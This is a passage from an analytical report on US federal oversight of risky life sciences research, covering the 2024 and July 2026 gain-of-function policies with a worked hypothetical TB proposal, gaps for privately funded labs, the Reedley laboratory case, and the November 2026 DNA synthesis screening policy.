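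The dispute was possible because P3CO screened proposals for funding, so federal officials had no occasion to screen an experiment that did not appear in one. The other federal rules did not cover the work either. The COVID-19 virus was not a select agent or one of the 15 agents under the DURC policies, and the rule on SARS chimeras applied only to mixtures with the 2003 SARS virus. As a result, only local reviewers had to look at the experiment before it began.

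### The policy of May 2024

On 6 May 2024 the White House science office published the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which was to replace the DURC policies and P3CO a year later. The new policy combined them into one process with two categories of research.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces | The DURC policies | P3CO |
| Pathogens covered | All select agents, and most other pathogens that can cause serious or lethal human disease | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or any that the experiment could turn into one |
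| Results covered | Nine, including easier spread, worse disease and resistance to treatment | Easier spread, worse disease or escape from immunity in people; also any work with an extinct pandemic pathogen or an existing PEPP |
| Federal review | The funding agency | The funding agency and a panel from its parent department |
| Who decides | A senior career official or equivalent | An official at the level of assistant secretary or above, or a designated deputy |
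| Progress reports | Every year | Every six months |

Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, or PEPPs. The new definition corrected two weaknesses of P3CO. It depended mainly on the likely result of the experiment, so research could fall under it even if the starting virus was harmless to people. It also no longer required the resulting pathogen to be highly virulent. Pathogens likely to cause moderate disease were included if they could spread widely, because COVID-19 had shown that a virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still overwhelm hospitals.

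The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", as GAO had asked HHS to do. A result met the definition if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident that it would happen, but highly unlikely results did not count. This was clearer than P3CO, although experts could still disagree about whether a one-in-fifty chance was trivial.

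A proposal would have gone through these steps:

1. The scientist judged whether the work might fall into either category and said so in the application.
2. The agency completed its scientific review. If it was considering funding the work, it told the institution.
3. The institution's review entity, a committee of at least five members, confirmed the category. The institution had 30 days after that review to notify the agency.
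4. The committee and the scientist weighed the risks and benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The plan was due within 90 days of the decision on the category.
5. The agency reviewed the plan, if possible within another 90 days. For Category 2, it first sent the proposal to the department's panel, whose members could not report directly to the head of the agency component that might fund it.
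6. A senior official decided. The experiments in question could not start until the agency had approved the plan.

Drafting and reviewing the plan could therefore take about six months after the committee's decision, or longer if the agency missed its 90-day target. In an emergency, the head of a department could suspend the process for research on a particular pathogen, for 180 days at a time. If ongoing work turned out to fall into either category, the scientist had to stop and notify the institution and the agency. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for the project and for its other life sciences research.

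Parker welcomed the policy but doubted that it would catch all the research it covered. The process began with the scientist, who might not recognise the risk or might want to avoid a long review. It was unclear who would find the projects that scientists failed to flag. The policy created no new duty to report accidents, even for work on potential pandemic viruses. The department that paid for research would still decide whether it was safe enough, and Parker wanted Congress to create an independent authority instead.

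He also found the policy weaker than its 2014 predecessor on privately funded work. Agencies would ask institutions that received federal money to state that they applied similar controls to their other research, and to report each year how many studies those controls covered. If the policy had been in force in 2022, Boston University's own committee might have had to review its experiment for pandemic risk, but NIH would probably still have learned about it from the news.

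The people who would have had to run the system had more practical complaints. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers spent two days discussing the policy at a workshop in Reno, Nevada. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that they supported the policy's aims but found its language ambiguous and the federal guidance insufficient. One participant said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently. Participants were invited by the organisers, so the workshop can't show how common these views were. But the experienced staff who attended were still unsure what the policy covered seven months before it was due to take effect, despite an 85-page guide published with it.

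On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be revised or replaced. Gillum and colleagues treat the order as having rescinded the policy. The order also called for a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June NIH suspended its funding for such projects until a new policy was in place. The new policy came out in July 2026.

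## Taking a proposal through the July 2026 policy

In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), President Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline was 2 September 2025, but the replacement, dated 20 July 2026, came out on 28 July, more than ten months late.

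### The suspended projects

On 7 May 2025, within two days of the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June, it gave grant holders until the end of the month to search their own projects for any such research that it had not already identified (NIH, 2025).

In July NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist research organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis (TB) and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 TB projects among them. In a letter to the White House, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

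Drug resistance is one of the main obstacles to treating TB, so research on the disease often comes close to the order's definition of dangerous research, which included giving an agent resistance to useful treatments. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 TB awards for that reason. Treatment Action Group argued that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some of the studies were meant to weaken the bacterium.

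NIH and its critics largely agree on how the list came about. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged safe. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, said that this returned nearly a dozen TB studies to the list after NIH's own reviewers had cleared them. In a post preserved in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH replied that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" when the order required a temporary pause for every project that could qualify.

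NIH's reading was defensible for a short pause, since it makes sense to stop doubtful work while experts review it. It became much harder to defend as the months passed, because the pause also delayed the expert judgement that could have let the harmless projects proceed.

### Four categories of research

The July 2026 policy sorts the research it restricts into four categories. The U.S. Government set them out in a table, which reads in plainer words as follows:

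| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) | Research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Banned |
| Potential DGOF | Research that could potentially lead to any of the same outcomes, with the same possible consequences | Allowed after review and a recommendation by the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) |
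| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Any life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other risky international research | Research that could reasonably threaten public health, safety and security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

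The seven outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- undermining immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

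Five of these outcomes closely follow the Fink Report's 2004 list. A footnote extends the first outcome to mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

The outcomes apply to any biological agent, a term that is defined very broadly. It includes microorganisms and toxins, natural or engineered, that can harm any living thing, spoil food or equipment, or damage natural resources. A mould that ruins stored fruit would qualify, so a scientist who made it slightly hardier would have produced one of the seven outcomes. Only the test of "significant negative societal consequences" would keep the experiment out of the banned category.

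That test covers substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade restrictions on an important farm product. Effects on several sectors can be counted together, and harm from the release of information can count too. The policy sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The research only has to be capable of causing such harm, so a reviewer must decide how far-fetched a chain of events to consider.

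### Before the proposal goes in

Suppose a university team wants NIH money to find out why an important TB drug fails in some patients. Most of the project compares bacteria that hospitals have already collected. A smaller part involves experiments that might make some bacteria more resistant to the drug. The TB bacterium is not a select agent, so the team does not need to register with the FSAP.

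The lead scientist must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. Everyone who applies for federal life sciences money has to do this, including a botanist who studies pollen. When deciding, the scientist must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, though the policy does not explain the last of these.

In the TB project, the relevant outcome is resistance to a useful drug, which the smaller set of experiments could produce. It is harder to judge whether the consequences could be significant. An escape might cause a few difficult cases if other drugs still worked well against the altered bacteria, but it could be much worse if few did. The policy doesn't specify whether to judge the consequences with the laboratory's precautions in place or to assume that the precautions have failed.

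The scientist concludes that the project may be potential DGOF and takes it to the university's institutional review entity (IRE). This committee needs at least five members with enough expertise to review such research, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The scientist and the committee must then write an initial risk-benefit analysis together before the university submits the proposal, so the scientist helps assess the risks of a project while standing to gain from its grant.

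The university's designated contact official for DGOF must also certify, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful. Separately, the university must attest that it has evaluated the proposal for gain-of-function and foreign research concerns, and that the scientist's attestation is correct, which means vouching for a scientific prediction as well as the scientist's honesty.

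### At the agency and the review body

If NIH is considering the proposal for funding, its staff check the attestation. They must also look for covered research that applicants failed to identify, so the process no longer depends wholly on scientists to flag their own work. NIH then notifies the university and the ITPRB and requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The policy sets no deadline for the university to write them.

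The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to ensure that no DGOF research takes place. It must also include safeguards, such as computer security, limits on who can enter the laboratory, and notice to a journal's publisher before the team submits a paper. The TB team might drop the riskier experiments and rely on resistant bacteria from patients. Or it might commit to stop if resistance passed a stated level, much as NIH required EcoHealth Alliance to stop if a hybrid virus grew too well.

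The ITPRB reviews these documents for every federal agency. Together, its members must cover more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to contribute information. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the material, where practicable. An agency can ask the ITPRB to complete its review within 30 days if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the research is either necessary to respond to a declared emergency or critical to national security.

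NIH makes the final funding decision. Under the policy, the ITPRB's recommendation informs that decision, but funding is allowed only after a review that ensures the work is not DGOF. The policy doesn't state whether NIH could fund a project after an unfavourable recommendation.

The name "independent third-party" also somewhat overstates the body's independence. The agencies that pay for research set it up, and government officials may sit on it, although members must have no conflicts of interest. GAO noted two bills from March 2025, one in each chamber of Congress, that would go further by creating an independent board with the power to approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research.

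The ITPRB still improves on P3CO because it serves the whole government instead of one department and must publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed.

### After the award

If NIH funds the TB project, the scientist must follow the approved plan as a term of the award. The IRE checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan and that the precautions still suit the work. NIH must approve any change to the plan, and the committee keeps records to show that the university has complied.

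Now suppose that, eight months in, the bacteria become more resistant than expected. If this increases the risk of a DGOF outcome, the scientist should stop and notify the committee, the university's designated contact and NIH. They then decide whether to adjust the plan or seek another review. If the research may have become DGOF, the scientist must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

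If a colleague's project never went to the ITPRB but begins to look like potential DGOF, the colleague should likewise halt the work, write an initial risk-benefit analysis with the committee and inform the funding agency. The 24-hour deadline applies only if the work may be DGOF itself.

The policy contains no instructions for the resistant bacteria. The possession rules forbid keeping the product of an unapproved restricted experiment, but they do not cover the TB bacterium. The team could therefore stop its experiments on time, report them and still keep the new strain in the freezer. NIH could close this gap through its guidance or the terms of each award.

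The policy places few controls on publication. If a journal asks authors to identify research of this kind, the team must describe its precautions and the committee's review when it submits the paper. The policy suggests that editors consider stricter review of such manuscripts, but does not require it.

### Work abroad

The TB team may want a partner in a country where the disease is common. If the US government has designated that country as one of concern, federal money cannot pay for the work there. The ban covers all life sciences research, dangerous or not. That includes every branch of biology, so even a survey of wild flowers would be barred. For listed institutions and people, the ban applies only to research outside the United States.

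The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of State, Agriculture and HHS decide who goes on the list. They must review it at least once a year.

For other countries, the head of each funding agency decides whether local oversight is adequate, so NIH and USDA could reach different conclusions about the same country. The table restricts only research that could reasonably pose a threat, but under the policy's section on procedure, the agency must also ensure that the institution doing the work complies with US biosafety and biosecurity standards for all other foreign proposals under consideration. The TB team's partner can therefore expect NIH to look at its precautions even if the work is routine.

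These limits address NIH's real difficulty in monitoring EcoHealth's partner in Wuhan. But a check before the award would not have made EcoHealth submit its later reports on time, and the new policy does not give American inspectors a right to enter foreign laboratories.

### Penalties and audits

An institution that breaks the policy's oversight, tracking or reporting rules may immediately lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Existing laws may add further penalties. Every life sciences award must include this warning, along with a term that allows the government to treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own.

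Each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Under the False Claims Act, a false statement generally has to be material, meaning it has to matter to the payment, before the recipient is liable. Because the recipient agrees to this in advance, a case should be easier to bring.

Scientists and institutions can be punished for an honest mistake. The policy lists deliberate false attestation as a violation, but it also allows the same loss of funding for "failure to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research". An agency can choose whether to impose a penalty, and a university's lawyers can't assume it will be lenient.

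A negative attestation is a scientist's statement that a proposal is not covered. The ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25 percent of these each year, but it could audit none and still comply. Auditing a full quarter might be impractical. If agencies considered 20,000 ordinary biology proposals in a year, for example, the ITPRB would have to audit about 20 every working day to reach 25 percent.

Even a modest programme of random audits would be useful, because outsiders had no way to check how NIH screened proposals under P3CO. But neither the attestation nor an audit of the proposal would reveal an experiment that the scientist left out or thought of later.

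The penalties also give universities a strong reason to be cautious, because wrongly clearing a project could lose them money across the whole institution, while an unnecessary review delays one project by some months. Many will probably send the ITPRB any project they are unsure about. HHS reviewed three proposals under P3CO in nearly five years, whereas NIH alone had suspended or flagged more than 200 awards under the 2025 order by July of that year. The order and the 2026 policy use somewhat different definitions, so the NIH figure is only a rough guide to the ITPRB's workload, but it suggests that the 90-day target will be hard to meet.

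### Problems in the drafting

The policy does not clearly distinguish DGOF from potential DGOF, even though that distinction determines whether a project can receive any money. Both categories cover the same seven outcomes and the same consequences. They differ in what the scientist intends and how likely the outcome is.

Research that "seeks" one of the outcomes is DGOF even if it will probably fail, provided the consequences could be serious enough. So if the TB team sets out to produce resistant bacteria to study, NIH could consider the project banned. If the team expects resistance only as a possible side effect, the project could go to review, even though the bacteria might be identical.

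Whether research that does not seek an outcome is banned depends on what counts as a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. The policy does define "has the potential", using the 2024 policy's test of a "non-trivial likelihood", but its definition of potential DGOF uses a slightly different phrase, "could potentially result". If the two phrases mean the same thing, research needs no review when the outcome is highly unlikely, needs review when the likelihood is non-trivial, and is banned when the risk is substantial. Two reviewers who agreed that the TB project had a one-in-ten chance of producing a dangerous strain could still disagree about whether NIH was allowed to fund it.

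ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, adds to the confusion with its official summary of the policy. Its web page, *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, defines DGOF as research that seeks, achieves or has "the potential to result in" one of the outcomes. Read literally, this definition would ban almost everything that the policy sends to the ITPRB. The policy should prevail over the summary, but researchers who consult the web page may abandon work that they could have submitted.

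The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. Its opening section describes DGOF research as work that nobody should do in any circumstance, because its benefits don't outweigh its risks. Yet a footnote to the definition of DGOF directs readers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against the possible harm, which would serve no purpose if the research is banned regardless.

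The most sensible reading is that the weighing helps decide whether a project is DGOF. This would also fit the policy's promise not to prohibit the development of essential medical products. It could help the TB team, whose results might lead to better treatment. But an experiment could then escape the ban because it is useful, even if it is no safer. The policy does not name anyone to make that judgement for work that looks like DGOF, since the ITPRB exists to review potential DGOF.

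The definition of a risk mitigation plan has a similar flaw. It ends by excluding any plan for carrying out DGOF or potential DGOF research, yet potential DGOF research needs a risk mitigation plan before it can be funded. The drafters may have wanted scientists to redesign each project until neither label applied, but then it is unclear why the policy also has detailed rules for potential DGOF projects that have passed review and been funded.

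The policy is also inconsistent about which institutions need an IRE. The section on responsibilities requires one only at institutions that propose or support research with the potential for DGOF, but the section on implementation requires one at every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. Under the implementation section, a small college that studies pond algae would have to find five qualified reviewers for research it never does.

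The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120. Institutions must have their systems ready by day 180, so the shorter deadline leaves them 60 days to act on the guidance, while under the longer one they could receive it on the day they must comply. NIH adopted the 120-day limit in its notice announcing the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

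Guidance could solve most of these problems. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2 September 2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework, with defined criteria for DGOF, that both human experts and AI systems could use to review proposals. Shared criteria would make decisions more consistent, but reviewers would still have to predict what an experiment will produce.

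### The administration's case and its critics

The administration presents the policy as a simplification. In its announcement, it called the earlier rules complex and subjective, and the new policy "a single, clear standard" that makes researchers, institutions and agencies accountable. ASPR adds on its page that DGOF research carries the highest risks to society without matching benefits. It says the policy aims to prevent catastrophe while keeping the country ready for biological threats and ahead in biotechnology.

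The claim about accountability is fairly strong, because one document now replaces four, and a named scientist and a named official must sign for each proposal. The claim about clarity is much weaker, as some people who share the administration's concern about this research have said.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter control of risky pathogen research, cautiously supported the order in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Other experts were already warning that its wording was vague enough to catch useful, low-risk studies. When the policy came out, Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, told *Science* that the ways agencies might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The article, which SEJ excerpted, also quoted a scientist who thought the policy was intended to have a chilling effect.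 Lipsitch's criticism is more useful to whoever writes the guidance because it concerns what the text allows, whatever the drafters intended. The suspended TB grants show that officials may well choose the restrictive reading.

In July 2025, ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, led a joint letter against the NIH suspensions, arguing that the research already received a high level of scrutiny and that stopping it would delay treatments and diagnostic tests. A year later, ASM warned that the new policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also feared that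 the restrictions would leave the country less prepared.

Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. But he welcomed the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards.

ASM speaks for scientists whose funding is at stake, but the TB cases are good evidence for its concern about breadth. Segal's alternative of better buildings and training is less complete. It makes accidents less likely and would probably be enough for the TB project, but it doesn't prevent the misuse of published results or help decide whether an experiment is worth even a small chance of a pandemic.

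### What was in place by mid-November 2026

Most of the system described above did not yet visibly exist four months after the policy was issued.

| Deadline | What was due | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The ITPRB | No public announcement found |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies' guidance for institutions | No NIH guidance found by 16 November |
| 17 November 2026 | The list of countries and entities of concern | Not confirmed either way |
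| 16 January 2027 | Institutions' committees, designated contacts, training and procedures; new terms in awards | Not yet due |

The best evidence about NIH comes from Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for the school's researchers. Its entries ran to 16 November and included NIH guidance of 13 November on a separate policy about DNA orders. It still listed the gain-of-function policy as a future change and advised researchers to keep monitoring the agencies. The school's staff would probably have noticed an NIH notice on that policy, but NIH still had a day left to meet its deadline. The list mainly follows NIH, so it is weak evidence about other agencies' guidance or the entities of concern.

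The deadline for setting up the ITPRB, by contrast, had passed four weeks earlier. The agencies may have set it up without announcing it, but the policy requires it to name its members and write a charter, procedures and criteria, and none of these had appeared publicly either.

The delay prolongs the suspension that began in 2025, which ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the ITPRB is in place. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the projects the agency had flagged were still paused in early September 2026, and Harvard's list gave the same status in November. By then, any award that NIH had suspended in July 2025 and not released had been on hold for about sixteen months. A new proposal like the invented TB project would also have to wait, because NIH could not send it through the required review.

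Universities are also preparing for a second change. On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend local biosafety review to more kinds of hazardous biological work, with more scrutiny for riskier projects. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH had not issued a final version by mid-November. If universities again use their biosafety committees for dual use reviews, the same people may have to learn both sets of rules within a few months.

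## What the rules leave out: private laboratories, synthetic DNA and computer design

The hypothetical TB project needs federal review because its team wants NIH money. If a company that takes no federal money ran the same experiments at its own site, no federal body would have to review them. The rules that bind a laboratory depend on whether the agent is on the select agent list and whether the institution takes federal money for life sciences research.

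| | Federally funded project | Privately funded project at an institution that takes federal money | Laboratory with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Select agent** | Possession rules, plus the July 2026 policy's ban or review | Possession rules, plus a yearly report of any DGOF or potential DGOF research | Possession rules |
| **Unlisted agent** | The July 2026 policy's ban or review | A yearly report of any DGOF or potential DGOF research | No registration and no federal review |

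The rule on SARS chimeras is an exception to the last cell, because it applies to everyone and covers experiments that start with the unlisted COVID-19 virus. General laws on transport, workplace safety and biological weapons also apply throughout. But no overarching federal law governs laboratory biosafety, and the Congressional Research Service called the FSAP only a partial exception.

### Private money at a funded university

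The requirements in the middle column are new. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that receives federal life sciences money must evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it. It must have a way to find DGOF and potential DGOF research among its privately funded projects. Each year it must report what it finds to its main federal funder, which passes the information to the White House. The government promises to treat these reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so the public may see little of them.

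The institution must report this work but does not have to stop it, because the ban covers only federal funding. For privately funded projects, the policy "strongly encourages" procedures to prevent DGOF research.

If the policy had applied in 2022, Boston University would have had to assess its experiment with a hybrid COVID-19 virus and, if it counted as potential DGOF, tell its main funder. But a yearly report could easily have arrived after the experiment was over. Such reports should show the government how much of this research exists, which nobody knows at present, but they are a weak control on any single experiment. The 2014 DURC policy was stronger here because it required review of privately funded work with its listed agents.

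In a summary for clients, Cara Baer of the law firm Butler Snow (2026) writes that agencies still have to settle several points, including what a report must contain and how the duty applies to affiliated hospitals, joint ventures and separately incorporated research foundations.

The policy only encourages equivalent oversight at laboratories with no federal money, though failure to adopt it may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. President Trump's May 2025 order had given officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal funding. That deadline passed in November 2025 without a strategy, as Redfield and Moffit (2026) pointed out in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. The July policy directs an interagency working group to explore regulation and legislation for such research.

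### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH's draft of August 2026 would cover more private work at institutions that NIH funds. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), it would apply to all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not pay for. The current guidelines cover the same institutions and projects, but only for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would add unmodified microbes that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). A team that grew TB bacteria from patients without altering them would come under NIH's rules for the first time.

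In return, NIH would relax the rules for low-risk work. One member of the biosafety committee could approve some routine experiments on behalf of the rest, which the guidelines now forbid. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants, or plant pathogens that don't cause disease in people.

NIH's draft guidelines would also change accident reporting (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have to tell NIH about every incident in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory, every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, and any breach of the rules. They could handle minor incidents themselves, but would have to post all their incident reports on a public website. At present, outsiders must use the Freedom of Information Act to request the reports NIH holds. Campaigners had to use a similar state law to uncover the infection at Texas A&M.

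Public posting would make that kind of concealment harder. It could also give staff another reason to keep quiet about a mistake, so its value depends on whether institutions protect people who report.

The draft would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. It would still be a condition of funding, and NIH asked commenters how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions that don't take its money.

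### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small farming city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a hole in a warehouse wall. She had found an unlicensed laboratory, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later described in a report. City officials obtained a warrant and found blood and tissue samples, biological agents and about 1,000 mice, which workers said were genetically engineered to catch and carry the COVID-19 virus.

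The city asked for federal help. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the FBI declined to investigate, and CDC staff refused to speak to local officials and hung up on them more than once. The officials then asked their congressman, Jim Costa, for help. This account comes from the city and the committee, and CDC staff may remember the calls differently.

The CDC eventually examined what was in the building and counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and the deadliest form of malaria, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023). Neither is a select agent, so the possession rules did not require anyone to register to keep them.

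The rules would have applied to any select agent in the building, but some samples had no labels. Harper said in an account published by the Office of Rep. Jim Costa that the city and the county health department asked CDC to identify them, and that CDC refused. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that CDC cited its protocol. Local officials also had to arrange to destroy material described as Ebola after CDC failed to find the refrigerator that held it. Without a test, there is no good evidence of whether it was Ebola.

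CDC's refusal to test the samples matters more in this case than the limits of the select agent list. Possessing an unregistered select agent is a federal crime, so a strong law already covered the worst possibility, but without testing the samples, the government could not know whether anyone had broken it.

The city spent nine months dealing with the laboratory. By November 2023 its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was in jail and had pleaded not guilty to several federal charges, according to KMJ's *Reedley Lab Report*. The committee ended its inquiry that month, unable to say how dangerous the laboratory had been, and urged Congress to pay more attention to biosafety.

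If a law had required every laboratory to register its infectious agents, Reedley officials would have had an agency to call, and that agency would have had a clear duty to respond. But the law would not have led officials to the laboratory, because an operator who hides from the city would probably hide from a federal register too.

### Designs on a computer

Research can also fall outside the rules because it involves no pathogen. Scientists increasingly use software, including AI, to design biological molecules and organisms before anyone makes them. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists design new forms of a biological agent or build the software to do so. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, however the scientist designed it.

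Computational research loses its exemption only if it involves an entity of concern. A project to model harmless proteins with a university in a listed country would therefore lose its federal funding. An American team could still use a federal grant to design a more dangerous virus, as long as it did not propose to make one.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* presents the exemption as a line between high-risk research and purely technical studies. It also describes the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, whose priorities include biotechnology. There are good practical reasons for the exemption. A computer file cannot infect anyone, and researchers use similar software to develop drugs and vaccines. Without the exemption, agencies might also have to send a lot of harmless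 modelling to the ITPRB, because the policy's seven outcomes are so broad.

The main objection is that a design can do harm even if its author never makes the pathogen. The policy's definition of significant consequences includes harm from the release of information, and an author can't recall a design once it is public. Review at the point of manufacture also covers only people who seek federal funding for the work. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged the danger, warning that AI could open new ways for malicious people to synthesise pathogens.

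The exemption is reasonable for general software and most modelling, but much harder to justify for a project whose stated aim is to design a more transmissible virus. The policy could have kept that narrow category of projects under review without slowing drug research.

For now, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The sentence creating the group sets no deadline and gives it no power to restrict anything. The policy also does not license the AI models that might produce dangerous designs.

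### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist usually needs made-to-order DNA to turn a design into an organism. Customers send a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. The supplier can therefore check an order before any dangerous material exists, whether the customer is a university or a laboratory that inspectors don't know about. Some laboratories instead make DNA on the spot with machines called benchtop synthesisers.

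The White House first attached such checks to research grants in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes limits on where recipients of federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. The framework relied largely on suppliers to confirm their own compliance. It was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would also have to screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble a listed agent. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared eleven days before that date.

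On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks.

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

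- pass every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) through a verified screening system
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. It may have limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm that identifies them, and verify the screening systems. It will also test systems and suppliers by acting as an adversary might. This is the biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, because buyers will no longer have to take a supplier's word that its screening works.

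A buyer that breaks the rules faces much the same penalties as under the July policy. As under that policy, the government can hold an institution responsible for one researcher's violation.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The specialists it quotes mostly approved. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. NTI found the same weakness in the text of the requirements, which makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

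Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that the policy would make it harder to misuse DNA, though he found some important wording vague and expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was more reserved, noting, according to 王, that the policy covers only the United States and only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but does not require it. She considered screening necessary but wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against pandemics of any origin.

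*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, welcomed the policy as a big step but said it leaves some problems open. The post also warned that advances in AI may make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers keep updating them.

### Bills to screen every order

The new policy binds federally funded buyers and affects suppliers only through them. A supplier with both federal and private customers may well screen all its orders, since running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than competitors that screen.

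That helps to explain why parts of the industry want a law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American synthetic DNA companies also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

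Congress has several bills on gene synthesis to choose from. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* favours the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That bill would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would use audits and adversarial tests to check compliance. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would also make screening mandatory, while the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would mainly direct NIST to develop technical standards.

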